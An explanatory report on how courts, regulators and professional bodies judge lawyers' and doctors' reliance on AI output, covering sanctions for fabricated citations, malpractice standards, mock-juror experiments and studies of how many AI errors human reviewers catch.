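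Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyers Use of GenAI ABA Formal Opinion 512* quotes the opinion's central passage, under which the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the specific task. The opinion allows a lawyer to check less if experience with the tool provides a reasonable basis for relying on it. In an example similar to the lease table, a lawyer who wants an AI summary of many long contracts doesn't have to read them all if the lawyer first tested the tool on a smaller set, compared its summaries with the contracts, and found them accurate.

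The opinion does not specify how large the smaller set must be or what counts as accurate. A lawyer who reads 20 leases and finds no mistakes in the summaries has followed the example, but the AI system could still have an error rate of about 14%.

LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI ABA Says Lawyers Must Have* (2024) reports that the opinion also treats tools designed for legal practice differently from general ones. This is sensible for some tasks, but legal tools can produce fake cases too. In *Cojom v. Roblen, LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut, the fabricated citations came from Descrybe.AI, a legal research tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer $4,000 for a motion containing eight fake citations from a leading, widely used research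 tool.

The standard is stricter for anything a lawyer files in court. According to Law360's *ABA's 1st Generative AI Opinion Points Attys To Ethical Duties*, lawyers must review the analysis as well as the citations and correct misleading arguments. They must also correct any failure to include controlling authority, meaning a decision that the court has to follow. A lawyer can find such an omission only by redoing some of the research, so Opinion 512 implicitly requires that time-consuming work.

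### New York and England

New York's courts adopted a policy known as Part 161 in March 2026, which took effect on 1 June. It permits AI and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Williams explains that where a judge has adopted the rule, anyone who files a paper must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of the tool, "carefully review" what it produced, and "independently ensure" that the filing contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing, the filer certifies that the review took place.

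The last of these duties is clear, and a lawyer can prove compliance by keeping a list of the citations and who looked them up. It is much harder to tell whether a review was careful enough, or whether someone understands a tool's limits. People without a lawyer owe the same duties. They can look up a case on a free website but may not know whether an argument overstates it.

New York's courts are more cautious about their own work. Their internal policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research by judges and staff, because the tools may produce false citations and analysis. Employees may use approved tools, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it is accurate enough for a particular job.

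The English High Court set out a similar duty in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* in June 2025, when it considered two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five authorities that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, so the solicitor could not shift the blame to his client. The judges added that guidance alone was insufficient and that they expected the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it.

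### Verification policies

A written policy does not protect a lawyer who ignores it. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The firm had been using its research tool for about 90 days, and the vendor had built it for the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. She used it for a Mississippi case anyway and verified nothing. The judge counted both facts as evidence of bad faith, fined her $3,500 and barred her from taking new cases in that court for two years.

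A policy may still protect the firm. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. In *Leiske*, Will applied Delaware's version of the rule and ordered the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why it should not share responsibility. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, November 2026) reports that Will found exceptional circumstances because the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed the firm's training on AI ethics. She did not hold it responsible, but ordered the lawyer, Richard Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself.

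Both results are defensible for the people involved, but together they reward a firm for writing a policy and recording who has taken the training, whether or not anyone checks the briefs. Courts could reduce this problem by asking firms for evidence that lawyers follow the policy, such as a log of citation checks from a random sample of recent filings. In her order, Will did ask how Rollo's brief had gone through cite-checking, but she asked the firm mainly about its policies, training and procedures.

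### Local counsel

A lawyer from another state who wants to appear in a US court usually needs a local lawyer to sponsor them. The local lawyer often signs papers the visitor has written. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc*, a Pennsylvania case, Kearney (2026) points out that local lawyers swear to ensure the visitor follows the court's rules.

The *Withers* court applied this strictly. Neither local lawyer knew that the visitor had used AI. One discussed the drafts with her but did not look up the cases, and the other let his colleague add his signature to papers he had not read. The judge found them careless but not dishonest, fined each $1,000, removed them from the case and referred them for discipline.

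A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient in November 2026. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct by filing a brief that cited authorities AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors.

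Both courts held that the local lawyer had broken the rules, so a late draft does not remove the duty to check. They differed over the penalty. If courts regularly excused local lawyers for receiving papers late, visiting lawyers could protect them by sending everything an hour before the deadline. Looking up thirty citations at two minutes each takes an hour, so a local lawyer who insists on receiving the brief a day ahead has little excuse for not checking them.

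### Errors in the argument

Courts have been more lenient about AI errors that are not false citations. *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc* (Choe-Groves, decided August 2026) was a dispute over the meaning of terms in a patent. The plaintiff's lawyer used an AI system to outline and draft a reply brief. He jumped between sections while editing, believed he had covered them all, and missed a one-page section that proposed a different meaning from the one his client had been arguing for. The authorities cited in the brief were genuine.

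He found the mistake himself, told the other side, and joined them in informing the court. He argued that he had not broken Rule 11, because the error was more like taking a position that a court later rejects. Choe-Groves did not accept that it was so minor, since the other side had spent time answering arguments he then withdrew. She declined to sanction him, citing his candour, but warned that further AI mistakes in the case might lead to sanctions.

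The decision is weak evidence of how carefully a lawyer must review an AI-written argument. The lawyer admitted that he had never read the whole brief before filing it, and reading it all is a minimal requirement. None of these rulings decides the harder case of a lawyer who read every page attentively and still missed a subtle flaw in the reasoning. This may be because it is hard to tell whether such a flaw came from the AI system or from the lawyer.

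Candour affects the penalty more consistently than any other factor in these cases. Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer who filed a brief with invented quotations, then told the court he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he knowingly violated his duty to be honest with the court. The safest course for a lawyer who discovers an AI error is to report it at once, reread every authority in the filing, and correct the substance.

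### Procedure in place of evidence

If the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, a lawyer needs to know how often that tool fails at that task. Williams, who works for New York's appellate court, reviewed ten sets of rules, opinions, reports and training materials for the state's lawyers and courts, and found that they repeatedly call for this information. One course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a guide tells legal aid groups to set their own baselines for errors. Yet the state bar association concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

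Williams divides the missing evidence into three parts: how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them in time. Existing studies mostly cover the first, for a few products at a single date. In place of evidence on the other two, institutions have adopted procedures such as written policies, training, small private trials, and a requirement that a person review the output. These procedures are easy to audit, but a record that someone reviewed a brief does not show how many errors such a review finds. A lawyer who signs a brief can therefore formally satisfy the duty without anyone knowing whether the review worked.

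The argument is persuasive for legal reasoning but weaker for citations. Williams uses *Withers* as an example because the firm's policy required lawyers to verify but did not specify how much. But the lawyer in *Withers* had verified nothing, and a precise error rate would not have helped her, because a lawyer can look up all 30 citations in a brief without knowing how often the tool invents cases.

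Williams also argues that statistical methods do not apply to AI-generated documents because each one is unique, but this goes too far. Although each brief is unique, researchers could take 200 briefs written by the same tool and count how many misstate a case. Williams's own proposals call for failure rates of roughly this kind. The main difficulty is that expert lawyers would have to read all 200 briefs and might disagree about whether some of them misstate a case.

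There is good evidence for one use of software, finding the relevant documents among millions in a large lawsuit, which US courts have accepted for over a decade. Williams gives three reasons why it worked. The set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the law accepts a rate as the answer, since nobody expects a search to find everything. The lease table has the same features, so a team that extracts terms from 10,000 leases can measure its error rate in a way that a lawyer drafting a single brief cannot.

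### Error rates of legal AI tools

Williams cites two older studies that lawyers still quote. In a 2024 study, general-purpose models answered questions about case law incorrectly 58–82% of the time. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, and found that they gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. In June 2026, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still gave 17–33% as the rate for such tools.

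Both ranges are out of date because vendors have since replaced the underlying models. They don't show whether current tools are still wrong a third of the time or are now much better. The 2025 study is the only test of commercial research tools that Williams discusses, and its questions came from researchers, who may have asked harder ones than a typical lawyer would.

The newer results depend heavily on the task. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian law. They did well on settled contract principles and older cases but failed on recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to an act on enforcing contracts. On those changes, the rate of wrong answers given with high confidence reached 31.7% in the worst case. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy where the law had changed, so a lawyer who checked only the answers that sounded hesitant would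 have missed these errors.

The researchers also surveyed 380 law students. Those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often than the others. If practising lawyers behave the same way, many will start to check properly only after they encounter an error, and those whose tools rarely fail will have little reason to start.

Software can do part of the checking. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who inserted errors into legal briefs and used AI systems to look for them. The systems reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The system that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. Newer models did not always invent less than older ones.

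### Five options when checking is costly

Williams lists five things a lawyer can do when it would be expensive to verify an AI system's work. Suppose the landlord in the lease example is in a lawsuit, and its lawyer has to tell the court how many of the 10,000 leases let the tenant leave early. An AI system has counted 1,200. The lawyer could:

1. decline the task, and tell the client that nobody can produce a reliable count within the budget
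2. do without the tool, and have people read the leases
3. split the task, using the system only for parts where its performance is known and a person can check the result, such as finding every clause that contains the word "terminate", and leaving the interpretation to lawyers
4. use the tool and verify everything, which at $20 a lease costs $200,000
5. use the tool and verify what is practical, accept the remaining risk, and sign

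Williams believes the rules permit all five, although some may leave the lawyer liable. The rules do not permit relying on the tool without any verification or review.

Most lawyers will want the fifth option, and whether it is legal depends on what they leave unchecked. It is practically unavailable for citations, because courts treat the duty to check them as absolute. For the lease count, it looks much like the example in Opinion 512. A lawyer who takes this option can lower the risk by making the statement match the checking that was done. If people have read and confirmed 300 of the clauses, the lawyer can truthfully tell the court that at least 300 leases contain one, or can present the 1,200 as an estimate and describe the sample behind it. Nomura could similarly have described its loans accurately to investors.

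### The verification-value paradox

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that lawyers who use AI face a verification-value paradox, in which checking the output may take up the time that AI saves. In Williams's summary, the efficiency of AI gives lawyers more reason to verify its output by hand, so the net value of using AI is often negligible. A lawyer with no evidence about a tool's failures must either check everything or accept a significant risk.

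Whether the paradox holds depends on the kind of check. Suppose an AI system drafts a brief with 30 citations and saves a lawyer ten hours of research and writing. These figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

| Check | Time | Saving left |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each citation (2 minutes each) | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| Read the relevant part of each case (15 minutes each) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
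| Repeat the research to find missing authorities | 6 hours | a loss of 4.5 hours |

Looking up citations barely reduces the time saved, so the paradox does not excuse the failures in *Mata* or *Withers*. The paradox begins to matter when lawyers read the cases. A lawyer who wrote the brief by hand would have read them anyway, so part of the ten hours saved came from skipping work that the duty of care requires. If the lawyer also repeats the research to look for omissions, using the tool takes more time than it saves.

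The paradox is weaker for tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. An AI system might search 10,000 leases for a promise never to raise the rent and find one. A lawyer can read that clause in a minute, though finding it by hand could have taken weeks. The paradox is also weaker when the lawyer wants ideas for an argument and will research the promising ones anyway.

An AI system that finds a strong argument the lawyer would have missed may be worth using even if checking its output takes longer than drafting would have. People without lawyers have even more to gain. Low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems, and without AI their filings may be incoherent. But they are also the least able to tell whether an AI system's reasoning is sound, so the check that takes a lawyer the most time may be impossible for them.

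## How doctors' reliance on AI is judged

Courts judge doctors mainly by comparing them with other doctors, because a doctor cannot always check a conclusion quickly. A lawyer can confirm in two minutes that a case exists, but a doctor may have to operate or wait months to find out whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The comparison is difficult when AI is involved, because the profession has no settled way of using it.

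### The standard of care

In a malpractice suit, a doctor was negligent if the treatment fell below the standard of care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that this standard has traditionally depended on custom in the United States. Doctors must use the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under either standard, expert witnesses tell the jury how competent doctors behave. Courts typically protect a doctor who followed a practice accepted by a respectable minority of the profession, so custom protects doctors better than it protected Nomura.

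The English test of what a reasonable body of the profession would have done comes from a medical case, *Bolam*. A later case, *Bolitho*, added that the body's view must withstand logical scrutiny. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, confirms in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that the two cases still govern care that involves AI.

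In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied the American standard to a doctor who gets advice from an AI system. In their example, as Tobia and colleagues adapted it, a woman has ovarian cancer, and the standard dose of her chemotherapy drug is 900 mg every three weeks. The system recommends either that dose or 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepts or rejects the advice, which makes four cases.

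Under the traditional rule, if the patient is harmed, the doctor's liability depends only on the dose given. A doctor who gave 900 mg is probably not liable, even if the system had correctly recommended 4,500 mg, while one who gave 4,500 mg probably is, even if the system recommended it.

### Why doctors may use AI only for confirmation

A doctor who wants to avoid liability should therefore give the standard dose whatever the system recommends. Price and his colleagues concluded that the safest way to use medical AI was "as a confirmatory tool" (quoted by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*).

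This rule wastes much of AI's potential benefit. When the system recommends the standard dose, it may save time or catch a slip, but the doctor would usually have given that dose anyway. When it recommends an unusual dose of 4,500 mg for a patient who would benefit, the doctor has a legal reason to ignore it. The rule also discourages doctors from checking unusual recommendations, because a doctor who intends to reject them all gains nothing by finding out whether one is right.

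If enough oncologists come to follow unusual AI advice, they become a respectable minority, and the law starts to protect them. Rejecting the advice would take longer to become negligent, because the same doctrine would protect doctors who kept to the old dose. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have warned that if the law eventually pushed doctors to defer to AI, doctors could lose the skills they need to correct it.

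### How lay people judge the four cases

American juries decide whether a doctor was negligent, and they may not reason as legal scholars expect. In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 US adults online and gave each person one of the four versions of the cancer case. In every version, the hospital routinely used an AI system that regulators had approved, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

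In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. They also tested 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. German courts appoint medical experts whose opinion often decides the case, so the doctors' ratings are a rough guide to what such experts would think.

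| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Liable under the traditional rule? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Probably not | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Probably | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejects | Probably not | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejects | Probably | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment by Tobia and colleagues, lay people gave a better rating to a doctor who followed an AI system's advice to give five times the usual dose than to one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. Under the traditional rule, the second doctor should have been rated better. The lowest rating went to the doctor who gave nonstandard treatment against the AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues infer that lay people consider both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor followed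 the AI.

About a third of the participants failed comprehension checks, so the researchers excluded their answers. Participants who read about a doctor rejecting the advice seem to have failed more often, since they supplied 595 of the usable answers and the others supplied 761. This could have skewed the comparison, but the results held when the researchers added the excluded answers back.

The 2023 ratings are in the same order, but the differences are smaller. The penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7, and US adults no longer made a significant distinction between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Attitudes to AI may have changed in three years, or the samples may have differed. Either way, the more recent figures give doctors less reason to fear overruling an AI system.

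German adults rated rejecting unusual advice slightly higher (4.94) than accepting it (4.80), though this difference was not significant either. German doctors were more lenient overall and rated both kinds of acceptance at about 6. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the doctors, like the lay people, weighed both factors. But the statistical test for this was not significant among the doctors, so their answers are about as consistent with simply approving of doctors who follow the AI. If American doctors think the same way, their expert testimony could make juries more favourable to following AI.

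### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

The cancer experiments concern a choice between treatments. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues instead studied cases in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly divided each group into five, and each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

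| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

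In the brain-bleed case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was nearly 17 points higher when the AI correctly flagged the bleed than when no AI was used. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used. Each of the five groups had only about 130 people, so differences of a few points mean little.

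Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the radiologist, especially in the brain-bleed case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is "magic" and sympathize more with a doctor who contradicts it once they learn it makes errors.

This sympathy is partly misplaced. If half of the system's flags are false alarms, a flagged scan still has roughly an even chance of showing a bleed. The patient in the brain-bleed case was about to receive t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding much worse. A prudent radiologist who knew the false-alarm rate would take the flag seriously and look again or ask a colleague. Disagreeing with the system can be reasonable given that rate, but the rate is not evidence that this radiologist looked carefully enough before disagreeing.

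The 1% figure supports the defence better. If the system misses few bleeds and missed this one, the bleed may have been unusually hard to see. In a real trial, however, the error rate would have to come from tests of the version the hospital was using, on similar patients.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up experiment tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an early version of a paper published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, describes how 282 people read about the brain-bleed case. In both versions of the case, the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly saw no bleeding. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

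Among participants told that the radiologist did a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told of two readings. The experiment changed both the number of readings and their order, so it does not show whether jurors cared about the second reading or about the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

An unaided first reading is valuable because the radiologist examines the scan without knowing what the system concluded, which makes it a form of independent verification. But in the experiment, the patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for its legal benefits without knowing whether it finds more bleeds, much as law firms adopt review policies without measuring how many errors the reviews catch.

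A second reading takes time, and t-PA helps less the longer it is delayed. More than half of the participants still blamed the radiologist who had read the scan twice.

### What mock jurors leave out

These experiments use vignettes, short invented cases in which researchers change one fact and keep everything else the same. Vignettes are useful because most malpractice suits settle privately or take years. But the participants answered alone after reading a short text, while real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and argue with one another, which could strengthen or weaken their first reactions. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of verdicts, although the direction of the effects may still help lawyers negotiate settlements.

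All the cancer experiments used one patient and one drug. Lay people may find a fivefold dose more or less alarming than an unusual antibiotic, for example. The radiology results differed noticeably between two kinds of scan, which is a reason not to extend either set of findings to the rest of medicine.

The patient is harmed in every vignette, so the experiments measure only how likely people are to blame a doctor after harm occurs. A doctor's overall risk of liability also depends on how likely the harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. Suppose following the AI's advice has a 10% chance of harming the patient, and half of juries would then blame the doctor. The risk of liability is 5%. If rejecting the advice cuts the chance of harm to 4%, the risk of liability falls to 3%, even if three-quarters of juries would blame a doctor who overruled the AI. So a doctor with good grounds for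 thinking the advice is dangerous is legally safer rejecting it, which is also the right thing to do.

### The FDA's test of independent review

US regulators also ask whether a doctor can check an AI system's advice, but they use the answer to decide which software to regulate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including many computer programs. Congress has exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and does not bind anyone, but it explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

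1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information such as patients' records and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables them to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

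To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer state what the software is for and what information it needs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm works and how well it performed in tests. The output should identify anything missing from the patient's data. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure shows which guideline it applied and how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions.

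A doctor can check that program's advice by comparing the patient's record with the guideline. Other software is harder to check. If a program ranks cancer drugs using a statistical model, the doctor can read about the studies behind it, much as they might check an expert's credentials, but may be unable to work out why it ranked one drug first for this patient.

Sometimes a doctor has no time to review anything. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion. It also warns that urgency increases automation bias, because people cannot give other information enough thought. Such software remains a device under the agency's oversight. For example, the FDA intends to oversee a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble over the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules against one that estimates future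 risk from weight, smoking and a few test results.

Under this approach, when the doctor cannot check the advice, the manufacturer and the regulator have to do more of the checking beforehand. However, the boundary is unclear. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a note by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

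The FDA's test does not set the doctor's duty. Software that analyses brain scans is a device under the first criterion, even though a radiologist can check its output more directly than that of most software, by looking at the scan. Exempt software lets a doctor check its output but cannot make them do so. If a doctor had a week to decide and never read the guideline the program displayed, a patient's lawyer could use that in court, and the doctor would struggle to explain why they hadn't read it.

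### Disagreement, deference and written reasons

The experiments' results give doctors a motive to agree with an AI system when it flags something abnormal. Suppose it flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false alarms, as in the radiology experiment. A radiologist who orders further tests for all 100 patients never has to defend rejecting a flag, but 50 patients are tested unnecessarily. Baird warns in Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that such tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and that everyone bears the cost. Doctors get no credit in court for correctly dismissing false alarms, because unharmed patients do not sue.

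Doctors who always agree with the AI are not safe from blame either. Participants judged the radiologist whose AI system also missed the bleed no more favourably than one who had no AI, unless they learned how rarely the system missed a bleed. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision. It expects disputes over whether clinicians relied on AI appropriately or failed to use their own judgement.

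A doctor's best protection may therefore be a record of why they accepted or rejected the advice. NHS Resolution recommends recording this reason and the version of the tool used. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, adds that the system's recommendation cannot itself be the reason. A note that the bright spot on a scan is an old calcium deposit, unchanged since the last scan, meets this test, but "AI output reviewed" does not. RBS had no better record than that when it overruled its loan reviewers.

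None of the experiments described here tested written reasons, so their effect on jurors is a guess. The double-reading result is encouraging, because an opinion recorded before the AI's result appears is hard to dismiss as an excuse invented afterwards. But a note can also hurt the doctor by proving that they saw the warning, and if the reason it gives is poor, the patient's lawyer will read it to the jury.

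### No decided case yet

No court appears to have decided a malpractice case that depended on whether a doctor was right to rely on an AI system or to reject its advice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in late November that experts know of few precedents in fields such as radiology. NHS Resolution says that English case law has not yet clarified the standard for care delivered with AI. The first cases may be coming. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

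Doctors have reason to worry about liability when they use AI. Bettelheim describes Johns Hopkins University research in which people consistently considered doctors more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants to make AI companies carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure could help patients as well as doctors, since a radiologist who knows how often a system's flags are right can better judge when to take a second look.

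## How many AI errors human checking catches

A check on an AI system's output may impress a jury, but it helps patients, clients and investors only if it finds errors.

### Errors left after a check

If an AI system produces N outputs with an error rate of p, and a check finds a share d of the errors (the detection rate), then N × p × (1 − d) errors remain. If the error rate in the lease example were 1%, the table of 10,000 leases would contain 100 wrong entries, and the team's 80% check would leave 20.

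If a first check catches 80 of 100 errors, a second check with the same detection rate would reduce the remaining 20 to 4, but only if it is independent, meaning that it is as likely to find an error the first check missed as any other error. If both reviewers miss the same errors, 20 remain. Most pairs of checks fall between these two cases. The errors the first reviewer misses tend to be harder to find, so a second reviewer will usually catch less than 80% of them.

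The formula leaves out the errors that checking can introduce. If the reviewers wrongly change 1% of the 9,900 correct entries in the lease table, they add 99 errors while removing 80, so the table ends up with 19 more errors than before.

A team can estimate its detection rate by planting known errors in the review and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 40 of 50, the true rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The planted errors must resemble the system's real errors, including missing clauses, or the estimate will be too optimistic. Williams found no such evidence for legal AI, so most of the available figures come from other fields.

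### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when available evidence contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias might have the lease open at the right page and still approve the wrong rent figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias predates modern AI. In aviation, for example, users of automated systems followed incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the systems had not flagged.

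*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists scored 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists scored 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and 20% when they were wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was artificially high, so these figures do not predict how often radiologists err in practice.

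*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

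Only half of the cases contained an error, so accuracy in those cases may have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 60%. That would mean the doctors still got most of them right, but some may not have seen the error, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

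Members of the public did much worse on logic puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could ask a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to give the tempting answer on some questions and the right one on others. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, a detection rate of about 20%. They also rejected 7.3% of its right answers. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not.

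If the lease team's reviewers performed like this, they would reject only 20 of the 100 wrong entries, along with more than 700 right ones. They should do better, because they can look up the answer, whereas people solving a puzzle can check the chatbot's reasoning only against their own.

People do not always correct an AI system's error, even when the answer is on the same screen. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the proposed mark was too harsh in one version, where the fair mark was 8, and too generous in the other, where it was 2. When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one if they thought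 a colleague had proposed it, and the gap was 22% larger if they thought an AI system had. When it was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

Automation bias explains only part of this failure. Teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark still left almost half of the three-point error in place. People tend to stay close to any figure they have already been shown, so replacing the AI system with a trainee would not remove the problem.

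### Typing errors and errors of interpretation

The experiment most like the lease example is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models had made in earlier work. The detection rate depended heavily on the kind of error:

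| Error in the suggested figure | Equivalent in the lease table | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | $120,000 instead of $102,000 | 82% |
| Right figure from the wrong cell | Last year's rent | About 77% |
| Figure that breaks the task's definitions | Rent that includes service charges, when the column should exclude them | 31% |

The rates in the first two rows are close to the 80% assumed for the lease team. But if 40 of the table's 100 errors were of the third kind and the other 60 were wrong digits, the same reviewers would find about 62 of the 100. A team that tested its reviewers by planting only typing errors would not discover this lower rate.

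Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct figures. For one company, only 21% of people accepted the suggested figure, which was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

These were paid online workers who had read a short tutorial. Property lawyers would presumably understand a lease better, but they would still need to know how the table defines each column. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell whether a "rent" entry is wrong without knowing whether it should include service charges.

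### Conditions that change the detection rate

Errors in real work are usually much rarer than in these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and half of the recommendations in the Pakistan trial contained planted errors. In the lease table, a reviewer might approve 300 correct rents before reaching a wrong one, and by then would have good reason to expect the next to be right. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no effect on how well people checked the next seven. But three suggestions are too few to show how a whole day of correct ones would affect checking. Until a team has tested its own reviewers with rare errors, it is safer to assume that they will catch a smaller share of errors than people did in the experiments.

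Wrong answers are also harder to notice when an AI system states them fluently. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, Meta AI made the most high-confidence errors about Indian contract law, and its average reported confidence was 9.1 out of 10. In Shaw and Nave's study, participants with access to the chatbot were more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

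People cannot reliably tell when an AI system has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. A reviewer's statement that an AI system was helpful is therefore weak evidence that its output was correct.

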